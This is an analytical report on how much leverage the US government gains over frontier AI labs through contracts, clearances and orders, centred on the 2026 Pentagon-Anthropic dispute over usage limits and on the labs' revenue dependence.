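# How much control the US government gains over frontier AI companies that depend on it

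## The ties between frontier labs and the US government, and what leverage means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The four American labs most prominent in federal contracts are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division develops Gemini; and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which makes Grok. Federal agencies buy from these labs, clear companies for secret work, test new models before release, control exports, and can sometimes order a company to act. How much control these powers and purchases give officials over the labs' decisions came into dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to lift two limits on military use.

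### Who deals with the labs

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, signs the military contracts. One of its agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, decides which companies may handle classified information. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform that gives civilian agencies access to commercial models. Intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are also customers.

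The Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the labs. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is very small for its job. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and in November it had no permanent leader.

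The White House has been taking a more direct role in the government's AI work. In October 2026, officials planned to have three senior CAISI staff report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month, President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

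The government has been a customer for only about two years. The fullest public record concerns Anthropic, because the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed it in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract papers. A month after the agreements, Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. By the end of August 2026 ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, but Claude was not on it, as Vincent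 (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

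Neither the US government nor the AI industry acts as a single body. A threat from one agency is weaker when another agency still wants to work with the company. In April 2026, for example, weeks after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk, senior White House officials were talking with the company about collaborating on Mythos, its newest model at the time.

### Dependence and power

*Dependence* here means how much a company would lose if the government withdrew something it now provides or permits. *Leverage* means the power to use offers or threats to change what a company would otherwise decide.

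The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied the classic account of how the two connect. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as something a person or group simply has. X may dominate Y and defer to Z, so "X has power" means little until someone adds over whom. Emerson located one party's power in the other party's dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B controls. It falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, once A has counted the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

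Pab = Dba

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Each side usually needs something from the other, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab).

The government's leverage over a lab also depends on the lab's alternatives, which are easy to overlook. Suppose two labs each earn a tenth of their profit from federal work. One has commercial customers waiting for the same computing capacity and could replace the income within months, while the other could not. The government has far more power over the second lab, even though the two labs' accounts look alike.

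Emerson argued that two parties who depend on each other equally may each exert a great deal of control over the other. If the Pentagon turns out to need the labs badly, that gives the labs power over the Pentagon, but the Pentagon still has power over them.

Emerson argues that unequal relations tend to shift because the weaker side can reduce the imbalance. It can care less about what the stronger side provides, find another supplier, give the stronger side more reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternatives. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers in 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to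 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This made the department less dependent on any one lab, which reduced every lab's power over it. If the labs all refused the same contract term, their power would increase, because the department would have no other frontier supplier.

Emerson also described cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying is less painful. A lab that comes to believe in a policy it once resisted may have done this. It would still be just as dependent, and therefore still exposed to the government's next demand.

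### Customer, gatekeeper, sovereign

The government can pressure a lab in three roles. As a customer, it decides what to buy and on what terms. As a gatekeeper, it grants or withholds the facility clearances companies need for classified work, security authorizations for cloud services, export licenses, and permits for data centers and their power supply. These can take a long time to get. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance, for example, followed 18 months of vetting. As a sovereign, the government issues orders backed by law, such as export restrictions or demands under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense.

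The government relies on a company's dependence, in the strict sense, only when it acts as customer or gatekeeper, because only in those roles can it withhold or take away something the company has or hopes to have. A lab with no federal revenue, clearance or pending permit would still have to obey a lawful order, because its offices, staff and computers are within reach of US law, and selling less to the government would not change that.

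American courts make a related distinction in free speech cases, giving the government more latitude as an employer or buyer than as a sovereign. Government lawyers argued that the dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms and involved no protected speech. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. It held that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power", because it had gone well beyond ending a contract and had told defense contractors to stop even unrelated business with the company. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas the company feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

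In practice the government's roles overlap. An official who threatens to cancel a company's contract may also have a say over security clearances, so the company has to guess how far the threat extends.

### A bargaining test

Dependence sets how much a threat could hurt. Whether a company gives way also turns on what the demand would cost it and on how likely it thinks the threat is. A simple test puts these together. Let C be the cost to the company of complying, L the loss it would suffer if the government carried out the threat, and p the probability that the government would do so. The company gives way when

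C < p × L

If the government carries out a threat, it loses a good supplier, spends months migrating to another, and perhaps faces a lawsuit. The threat is credible only if the government would gain more than it loses by going ahead. When it would lose more, a well-informed company will set p, the probability that the government follows through, close to zero, and even a very large loss L will not change the company's behavior.

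The numbers in this example are invented. A lab's federal work is worth $120 million, and if excluded the lab could earn back $20 million by selling the freed capacity to others, so L is $100 million. The government wants the lab to lift a restriction on use, which would cost the lab $40 million in departing staff and lost customers. The break-even probability is therefore $40 million divided by $100 million, or 40 percent. If the lab puts the chance of exclusion at 50 percent, its expected loss from refusing is $50 million, so it complies. At 30 percent, the expected loss is $30 million, so refusing is the better choice.

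In the same invented case, replacing the lab would cost the agency $60 million, and a supplier without the restriction is worth only an extra $20 million to it, so the threat to drop the lab is a bluff. But suppose that excluding this lab would also get the other labs to give up the same restriction, and that the agency values this at $50 million. The total gain is then $70 million, which exceeds the cost, so the threat is credible. It would also be credible without any effect on other labs if a rival's model were already running on the same network and switching to it cost only $15 million.

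The effect on other labs may well matter too, though the arithmetic doesn't count it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to notice. But the government said the department could no longer trust the company to keep its models sound, and Stanciuc reported that the appeals court found "ample support" for the risk label. If distrust was the whole motive, the department excluded Anthropic to protect itself as a buyer, but other labs could still draw a lesson from the exclusion.

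The test should also account for how much complying lowers the probability of punishment. In the litigation, the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed, and the California court took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms would not have spared the company. A company that expects the same punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to give in. The same calculation works for offers if one replaces the threatened loss with the promised benefit and the chance that the government delivers it.

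The test is a way of organizing evidence, and nobody should expect to fill in the numbers. An outsider can often estimate L from contracts and company filings. C is harder to estimate, partly because some of it isn't money. Anthropic said that removing Claude's usage limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and if it means this literally, no contract is worth enough to outweigh C. The probability p is mainly the executives' own estimate. Officials may carry out a threat that hurts them more than it helps, out of anger or to protect a reputation for toughness, and a company that suspects this will take even such a threat seriously.

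### What the government might change

C also depends on what officials are asking for, so it helps to keep four kinds of decision apart.

*Permitted uses* are what customers may do with a model. The Pentagon's standard demand is an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the company's usage policy prohibits.

*Model release* is the decision whether, when and to whom a lab makes a model available. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The accompanying testing framework is voluntary. The White House finalized it in August 2026 but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

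*Safety policy* covers a lab's own rules on testing, safeguards and when to hold a model back. It sometimes overlaps with permitted uses. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a request concerns both what soldiers may do with the model and how the lab trains it to behave.

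A lab's *research priorities* are what its scientists and computers work on. Biddle found that in the July 2025 agreements, the four companies committed to building prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting.

Leverage over one of these does not necessarily extend to the others. Showing officials a model a few weeks early may disrupt a lab very little, while redirecting a research program could set it back a year and lead some of its best people to leave. The same threat might easily get officials the preview but fail to change the research.

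### Why agreement proves little

Labs and the government agree about a great deal, but an agreement isn't evidence of control if the lab wanted the same thing anyway. Emerson argued that power is visible only when one party demands something the other doesn't want, because only then is there resistance to overcome.

In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, according to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute in court. If that is right, those vendors' acceptance of the any-lawful-use clause is almost no evidence of government leverage over them. They may have had no objection, or have valued the business more than a limit they cared little about. Companies can also influence the government. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support,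 ABC News reported, so OpenAI's cooperation with government testing is poor evidence of coercion.

The government can have leverage over a lab even when their relationship is quiet. Emerson treated power as a potential that exists even when nobody uses it. A lab may do what it expects officials to want before anyone asks, which is called anticipatory compliance. This counts as leverage if the lab would otherwise have chosen differently, but it leaves no record of a demand or refusal and looks like agreement from outside.

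The most useful evidence of leverage is a case in which a lab had already taken a position, the government demanded that it change, and the lab then made a change that nothing else explains well. Such cases are rare, and even they can be hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The demand seems to have led the company to give way wherever it had little to lose, though it may have been ready to drop those restrictions for any large customer.

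## Government contracts as a share of lab revenue

Frontier labs get very little of their income from federal contracts. Anthropic has told investors that its share is below 1 percent, so losing the contracts alone would be a weak threat. xAI is harder to assess because it belongs to SpaceX, which earned about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from US agencies. Even for Anthropic, a fight with the government puts far more money at risk than the contracts pay.

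### Ceilings and payments

The $200 million attached to each of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements is the most the department may spend. The government "obligates" money when it legally commits to pay it, usually in stages. The Pentagon's public notice valued OpenAI's award at $200 million, but the department obligated just under $2 million at the start. The rest depends on what the department later orders. A company that loses such an agreement halfway through loses those future orders, which may be worth much less than $200 million.

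The General Services Administration's deals of August 2025 brought the labs almost no revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The labs presumably hoped that civil servants would get used to the tools and that agencies would later pay full price. If so, a lab that the government shuts out loses possible future sales more than current ones. Those future sales could be large, but no lab can count on them yet.

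### Anthropic's shrinking federal share

The ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement averages $100 million a year over two years. Because the company has grown so fast, that amount is a much smaller share of its revenue now than when the agreement began. The table compares the $100 million with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

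| Date | Annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| July to September 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15% |

The first two revenue figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and Anthropic reported the next two. The last is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion given in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In July 2025 the agreement was fairly large for a company of Anthropic's size. When Anthropic and the Pentagon broke in February 2026, it was worth at most 0.7 percent of revenue, and the share kept falling. Even if the department had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have added only 0.3 percent to revenue at the third-quarter pace.

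The best figure for actual sales to government is from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock offering, which put contracts with government agencies at less than 1 percent of annual revenue. Reuters saw the prospectus about three weeks before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) relayed the figure from Reuters.

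The dollar value of that upper limit depends on the year. One percent of revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $670 million. One percent of 2025 revenue would be less than $110 million, because Anthropic expected its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, $10.9 billion, to exceed its total for 2025. The 2025 figure seems likelier to be the relevant one, since that was the company's last completed year. In either case, the limit covers government agencies in general, so the Pentagon's share is smaller still.

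Losing the revenue would also have hurt Anthropic less than its size suggests, because in the spring of 2026 the company had more demand than computing capacity to serve it. It could have sold any capacity the government stopped using to other customers.

This gives some support to the government's argument that the dispute was an ordinary one over contract terms. A company is under little pressure to accept a buyer's terms when the contract is worth 0.7 percent of its revenue. If the Pentagon had simply let the agreement end, it would be hard to call that coercion.

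The same arithmetic gives small shares for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI put its annualized revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $100 million a year would have been at most 0.5 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, and the agreement's yearly ceiling is about 0.025 percent of that. Each share covers only one agreement, however, and both companies do other federal business. Google also sells agencies cloud computing and office software, and Alphabet doesn't report that revenue separately.

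### Palantir and SpaceX

Palantir makes data-analysis software, much of it for the military, and runs other companies' AI models inside its products. It doesn't train frontier models, but it is an example of heavy dependence on the government. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales to American businesses exceeded its sales to the US government for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

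Even so, the government share is large. A Chinese-language account of the earnings call, 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), put US revenue at $1.937 billion, of which $984 million was commercial. The other $953 million came from US government customers and made up 41 percent of Palantir's total revenue of $2.313 billion. With foreign governments included, the share is almost half. Palantir's share is therefore at least forty times Anthropic's, and losing the US government as a customer would threaten the whole company.

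xAI is harder to place because of its parent. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, together with the social network X. Its own prospectus put 2025 revenue at roughly $18.7 billion with all three businesses included, and one-fifth of that came from US agencies, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reported. The exact share was 20.9 percent, down from 25.2 percent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). No other customer accounted for more than a tenth.

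SpaceX's federal revenue for 2025 was about $3.9 billion. The $100 million a year that xAI could earn from its Pentagon agreement is 0.5 percent of the combined company's revenue and less than 3 percent of its federal revenue. Considering only xAI's contract would make the government's leverage over the company look negligible.

But suppose the Pentagon asked for a change to Grok that xAI's staff opposed. A threat to end the AI agreement would hardly matter by itself, but SpaceX's executives would also have to consider the company's rocket launches, NASA missions and Starshield, its satellite network for government customers, even if no official mentioned them. Some of the same agencies buy both AI and space services. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) lists NASA, the Department of War, the General Services Administration and intelligence agencies as the main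 federal customers, and includes AI products among the things they buy.

SpaceX is heavily exposed to the government. It has warned shareholders that worse relations with the Trump administration could hurt its government business, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). But a threat to drop SpaceX over a chatbot might not be very believable, because it is doubtful that officials would follow through. The government would have trouble replacing the company, which flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program in 2025.

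SpaceX's federal share has also probably dropped a lot since 2025, mainly because of AI. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, passing revenue from its Starlink internet service (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Total revenue for the quarter was $14.6 billion (Boucher 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). If federal sales stayed at their 2025 pace of about $1 billion a quarter, they made up 7 percent of that total, and more if they grew.

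Part of SpaceX's new income comes from renting out computing capacity, including to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the contract at a reported $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX more in three days than the Pentagon agreement could have paid Anthropic in an average year. A federal measure that badly damaged Anthropic would therefore also cost SpaceX, a major government contractor, a lot of money.

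### What the direct share leaves out

Anthropic's figure of less than 1 percent covers contracts with government agencies, but agencies can also get a lab's model through another company, as the Pentagon first did with Claude Gov. Amazon sells access to several labs' models through its Bedrock service. If a contractor or cloud provider pays the lab, the lab may well record the sale as commercial, so the true federal share could be higher than the reported one.

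Other companies build products on a lab's model and sell them to the government. The design software maker Figma, for example, used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it warned investors that a ban on Anthropic might hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company in this position would be sensible to get a second model working. It may then find it simpler to use that model for all its customers, and Anthropic would lose commercial revenue even if the company's federal sales were small.

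The number of companies that face this choice depends on how broadly a ban applies. According to Anthropic, Secretary Hegseth had implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Department of War contract. A manufacturer with one small military order would have to give up Claude entirely under the broad reading, but only for that order under the narrow one. A cautious legal department might follow the broad reading even if it believed the narrow one was correct.

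At the third-quarter pace, even a 1 percent cut in customer spending would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about $670 million a year, nearly seven times the average yearly ceiling on the Pentagon agreement. Almost all of L, Anthropic's possible loss in the bargaining test, would therefore come from customers other than the government.

The dispute didn't stop Anthropic's business from growing. Its annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026, the three months after the break with the government. Growth that fast could easily hide a loss of several percent from customers following the government's lead, and the company may have grown more slowly than it would have without the dispute. Large customers may also wait for a contract to expire before they leave. Growth slowed to 45 percent over three months in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributed this mostly to unpopular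 models, strong competition from OpenAI and problems with data retention.

The government could also scare off investors. Labs have to commit to data centers and chips long before the revenue arrives, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In June 2026, days after a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, Roytburg (2026) asked in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* whether the company's valuation allowed for a government willing to switch off its flagship product overnight. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," said David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst. He expected the two sides to reconcile within days and clash again some weeks later, and he thought Anthropic was hurting its own future valuation most.

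Investors had been less worried in the spring. In late May, about three months after the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. The round came before the June order, so it shows only that investors would accept the loss of a customer. By October the company had raised a total of $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. That is enough to get through a bad year in the markets, but it would cover only about a sixth of the company's computing commitments. The rest would have to come from revenue or more investors.

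### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that government action could cost it money, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company cites the president's February order that agencies stop using its models and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and says it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". The government has since lifted the June export restrictions that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, but the company warns that similar actions could follow.

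Anthropic also warns that commercial customers could delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company says the dispute could seriously harm its reputation whoever wins in court.

Such language is limited evidence of the actual risk, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for leaving one out. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The word "may" also doesn't commit the company to an estimate, whereas in court, where it needed to show harm, it spoke of billions of dollars.

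Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that warnings about government policy are routine, especially for federal contractors. SpaceX told its investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, as one would expect from a company with a fifth of its revenue at stake. Anthropic gives a similar warning with less than 1 percent of its revenue at stake, which makes sense only if the main danger is to its commercial sales.

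A company can also lose customers by being close to the government. SpaceX warned that it may be seen as close to Washington and the armed forces, and that this could put off foreign governments and commercial buyers, Washington Technology reported. A lab that sells worldwide has the same problem. If it gives the Pentagon what it wants, some customers abroad may trust it less, and any lost sales are part of C, the cost of complying.

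## Contract terms and the threat of termination

Ending a contract is the mildest penalty the government can impose on a lab, and procurement law makes it easy. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop doing business with labs unless they let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and offered to leave. Its competitors signed, though OpenAI and, reportedly, Google got some wording on the two uses that Anthropic had tried to rule out.

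### How a federal buyer walks away

Most federal contracts let the government cancel whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest, even if the seller has done everything right. Lawyers call this termination for convenience. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, requires the clause, which applies even if a contract omits it by mistake. In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project under a contract that left the clause out. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract and refused to award the builder its expected profit.

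If the government terminates a contract for a commercial product, such as software, it pays the company the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges that the termination caused. Suppose a lab has finished 40 percent of a $10 million job and must pay $500,000 to get out of a server lease it signed for the work. It can recover $4 million for the work and the $500,000. It can't recover the profit it would have made on the remaining $6 million, or money it spent earlier in the hope of winning larger orders, so what it loses is mostly future business.

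The government can often drop a lab quietly by letting its contract expire instead of terminating it. Many contracts run for a year and are followed by option years that only the government can exercise. If it lets an option lapse, it owes nothing for the later years and doesn't have to explain why.

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with the four labs are more flexible still. They are prototype "other transactions", which Congress lets the department sign outside the FAR. The two sides write their own termination terms, which typically let the department leave at short notice and pay only for finished work. If the department awarded the prototype agreement competitively, a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. A lab that loses its agreement halfway also loses that chance, which may well be worth more than the prototype money.

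Termination for default, which follows a failure to perform, is harsher. The company may owe the government the extra cost of buying elsewhere, and it gets a bad mark on its record. Contracting officers review each contractor's performance in writing at least once a year for later buyers to consult, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A company terminated for default can still do business with the government. The Pentagon terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for default on the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, and Trope cites both as examples of companies whose bids the Pentagon usually continues to consider.

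Contractors can't leave a contract as easily as the government can. Trope notes that the FAR's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a disagreement is pending, even if it thinks the government broke the contract. But it can decline the next contract, as Google did with Project Maven, which used machine learning to label objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 employees objected. Over the next three years, Google still won work from defense and intelligence agencies, including part of a large CIA cloud contract.

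The law limits the government's freedom to end a contract, but the limits are hard to use. Courts treat a bad-faith termination as a breach, but they presume good faith and require strong proof otherwise. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government may not end a contract to retaliate for protected speech. That case involved a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. The US District Court for the Northern District of California still accepted that the department may pick its own AI vendor, and left it free to end its agreements with Anthropic by lawful means.

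### The demand for any lawful use

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has long required agencies to buy commercial software under the maker's customary license, as long as that license fits federal law and the agency's needs. An any-lawful-use clause reverses this by leaving only the law and the department's own rules as limits on use. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* calls the language highly unusual.

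Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

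Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. While they were negotiating, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a January 9 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered its acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the military to have vendors' newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases.

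The department hadn't yet released the clause when LexBlog described the policy. The memorandum must also have made it harder for Michael to compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would have been hard to reconcile with his secretary's order.

On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed case for the two limits. He wrote that they came from "how these particular models behave" and weren't an attempt to second-guess the military. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor if it wanted one, which signaled that losing the contract wouldn't change Anthropic's position.

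By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

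Neither threat is an ordinary contract remedy. The department could have answered a refusal by ending the agreement, and Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition. Hegseth presumably went further because termination would not have gotten him the clause. The government later gave a different reason, which was that Anthropic also reached military systems as a subcontractor and ordinary procurement powers would not have dealt with that. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum justifying the designation, and that existing rules seem to cover risky subcontractors.

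Amodei refused on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the department could choose other contractors and again promised a smooth handover. The next day, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the designation followed.

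On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." If he meant it, the two sides were close to agreeing on wording, and the government was still negotiating after it had carried out its threat.

### The two limits and the argument about a veto

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on February 27, Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses with two exceptions, so it accepted nearly everything the clause would have allowed.

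The first exception was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that select and engage targets without any human involvement. Partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were acceptable. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and he offered joint research to make the models reliable enough for them, which he said the department had not accepted. The other exception was mass surveillance of Americans within the United States. The military could still use the models for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

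The limits may not have been absolute. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it gave the government its best argument, which was that a commander who needed an exception during an operation would have to phone a private company and wait for an answer. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

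The principle behind the objection is reasonable, because voters can hold the president and Congress responsible for how the military fights, but not a company's chief executive. "Mass surveillance" is also a vague term, so a military lawyer might have to guess how Anthropic would read it before approving a legal operation. Michael added that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software vendor, had once questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

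Still, "veto" overstates what Anthropic had, because it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If the department broke the terms, the company could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but wherever the standard disputes clause applied, it would have had to keep working until the dispute was resolved. Refusing the next model would have given it some power, because a department that wants every new release within 30 days can't be content with an old one for long.

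Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what its models could safely do. This is a good argument for the limit on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and if he is right, the limit is much like a manufacturer's safety warning. Military officers know better than Anthropic what a battle requires, but Anthropic probably knows more about how Claude fails.

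The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but Amodei's main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He may be right, but officials could fairly answer that Congress should decide what the law should be. Anthropic could reply that no company has to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong. Both answers are compatible with the two sides simply ending their contract.

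### What the other labs accepted

xAI agreed in February to supply Grok for classified systems. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, and Google signed on April 27. On May 1 the department announced arrangements with eight companies. Besides OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, they were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI startup Reflection. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

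The department had disclosed little about the contracts beyond that phrase when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on July 6. She requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The table compares the known terms with Anthropic's final position.

| Lab | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Technical safeguards |
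|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (not accepted) | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance | No access to models once installed |
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | Barred where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI runs them |
| Google (as reported) | "any lawful government purpose" | "should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Same wording | Google helps adjust them on request |
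| xAI | "lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI has published the most contract language. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause under which OpenAI's system won't "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore adds no restriction beyond the existing rules, which are permissive. As Warren pointed out, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department has wide discretion over what counts as appropriate.

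OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they later change. The published wording supports this only in part. A sentence on testing autonomous systems cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, so a later version arguably wouldn't apply. The sentence on human control gives no date, so a court could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force when the military uses the model.

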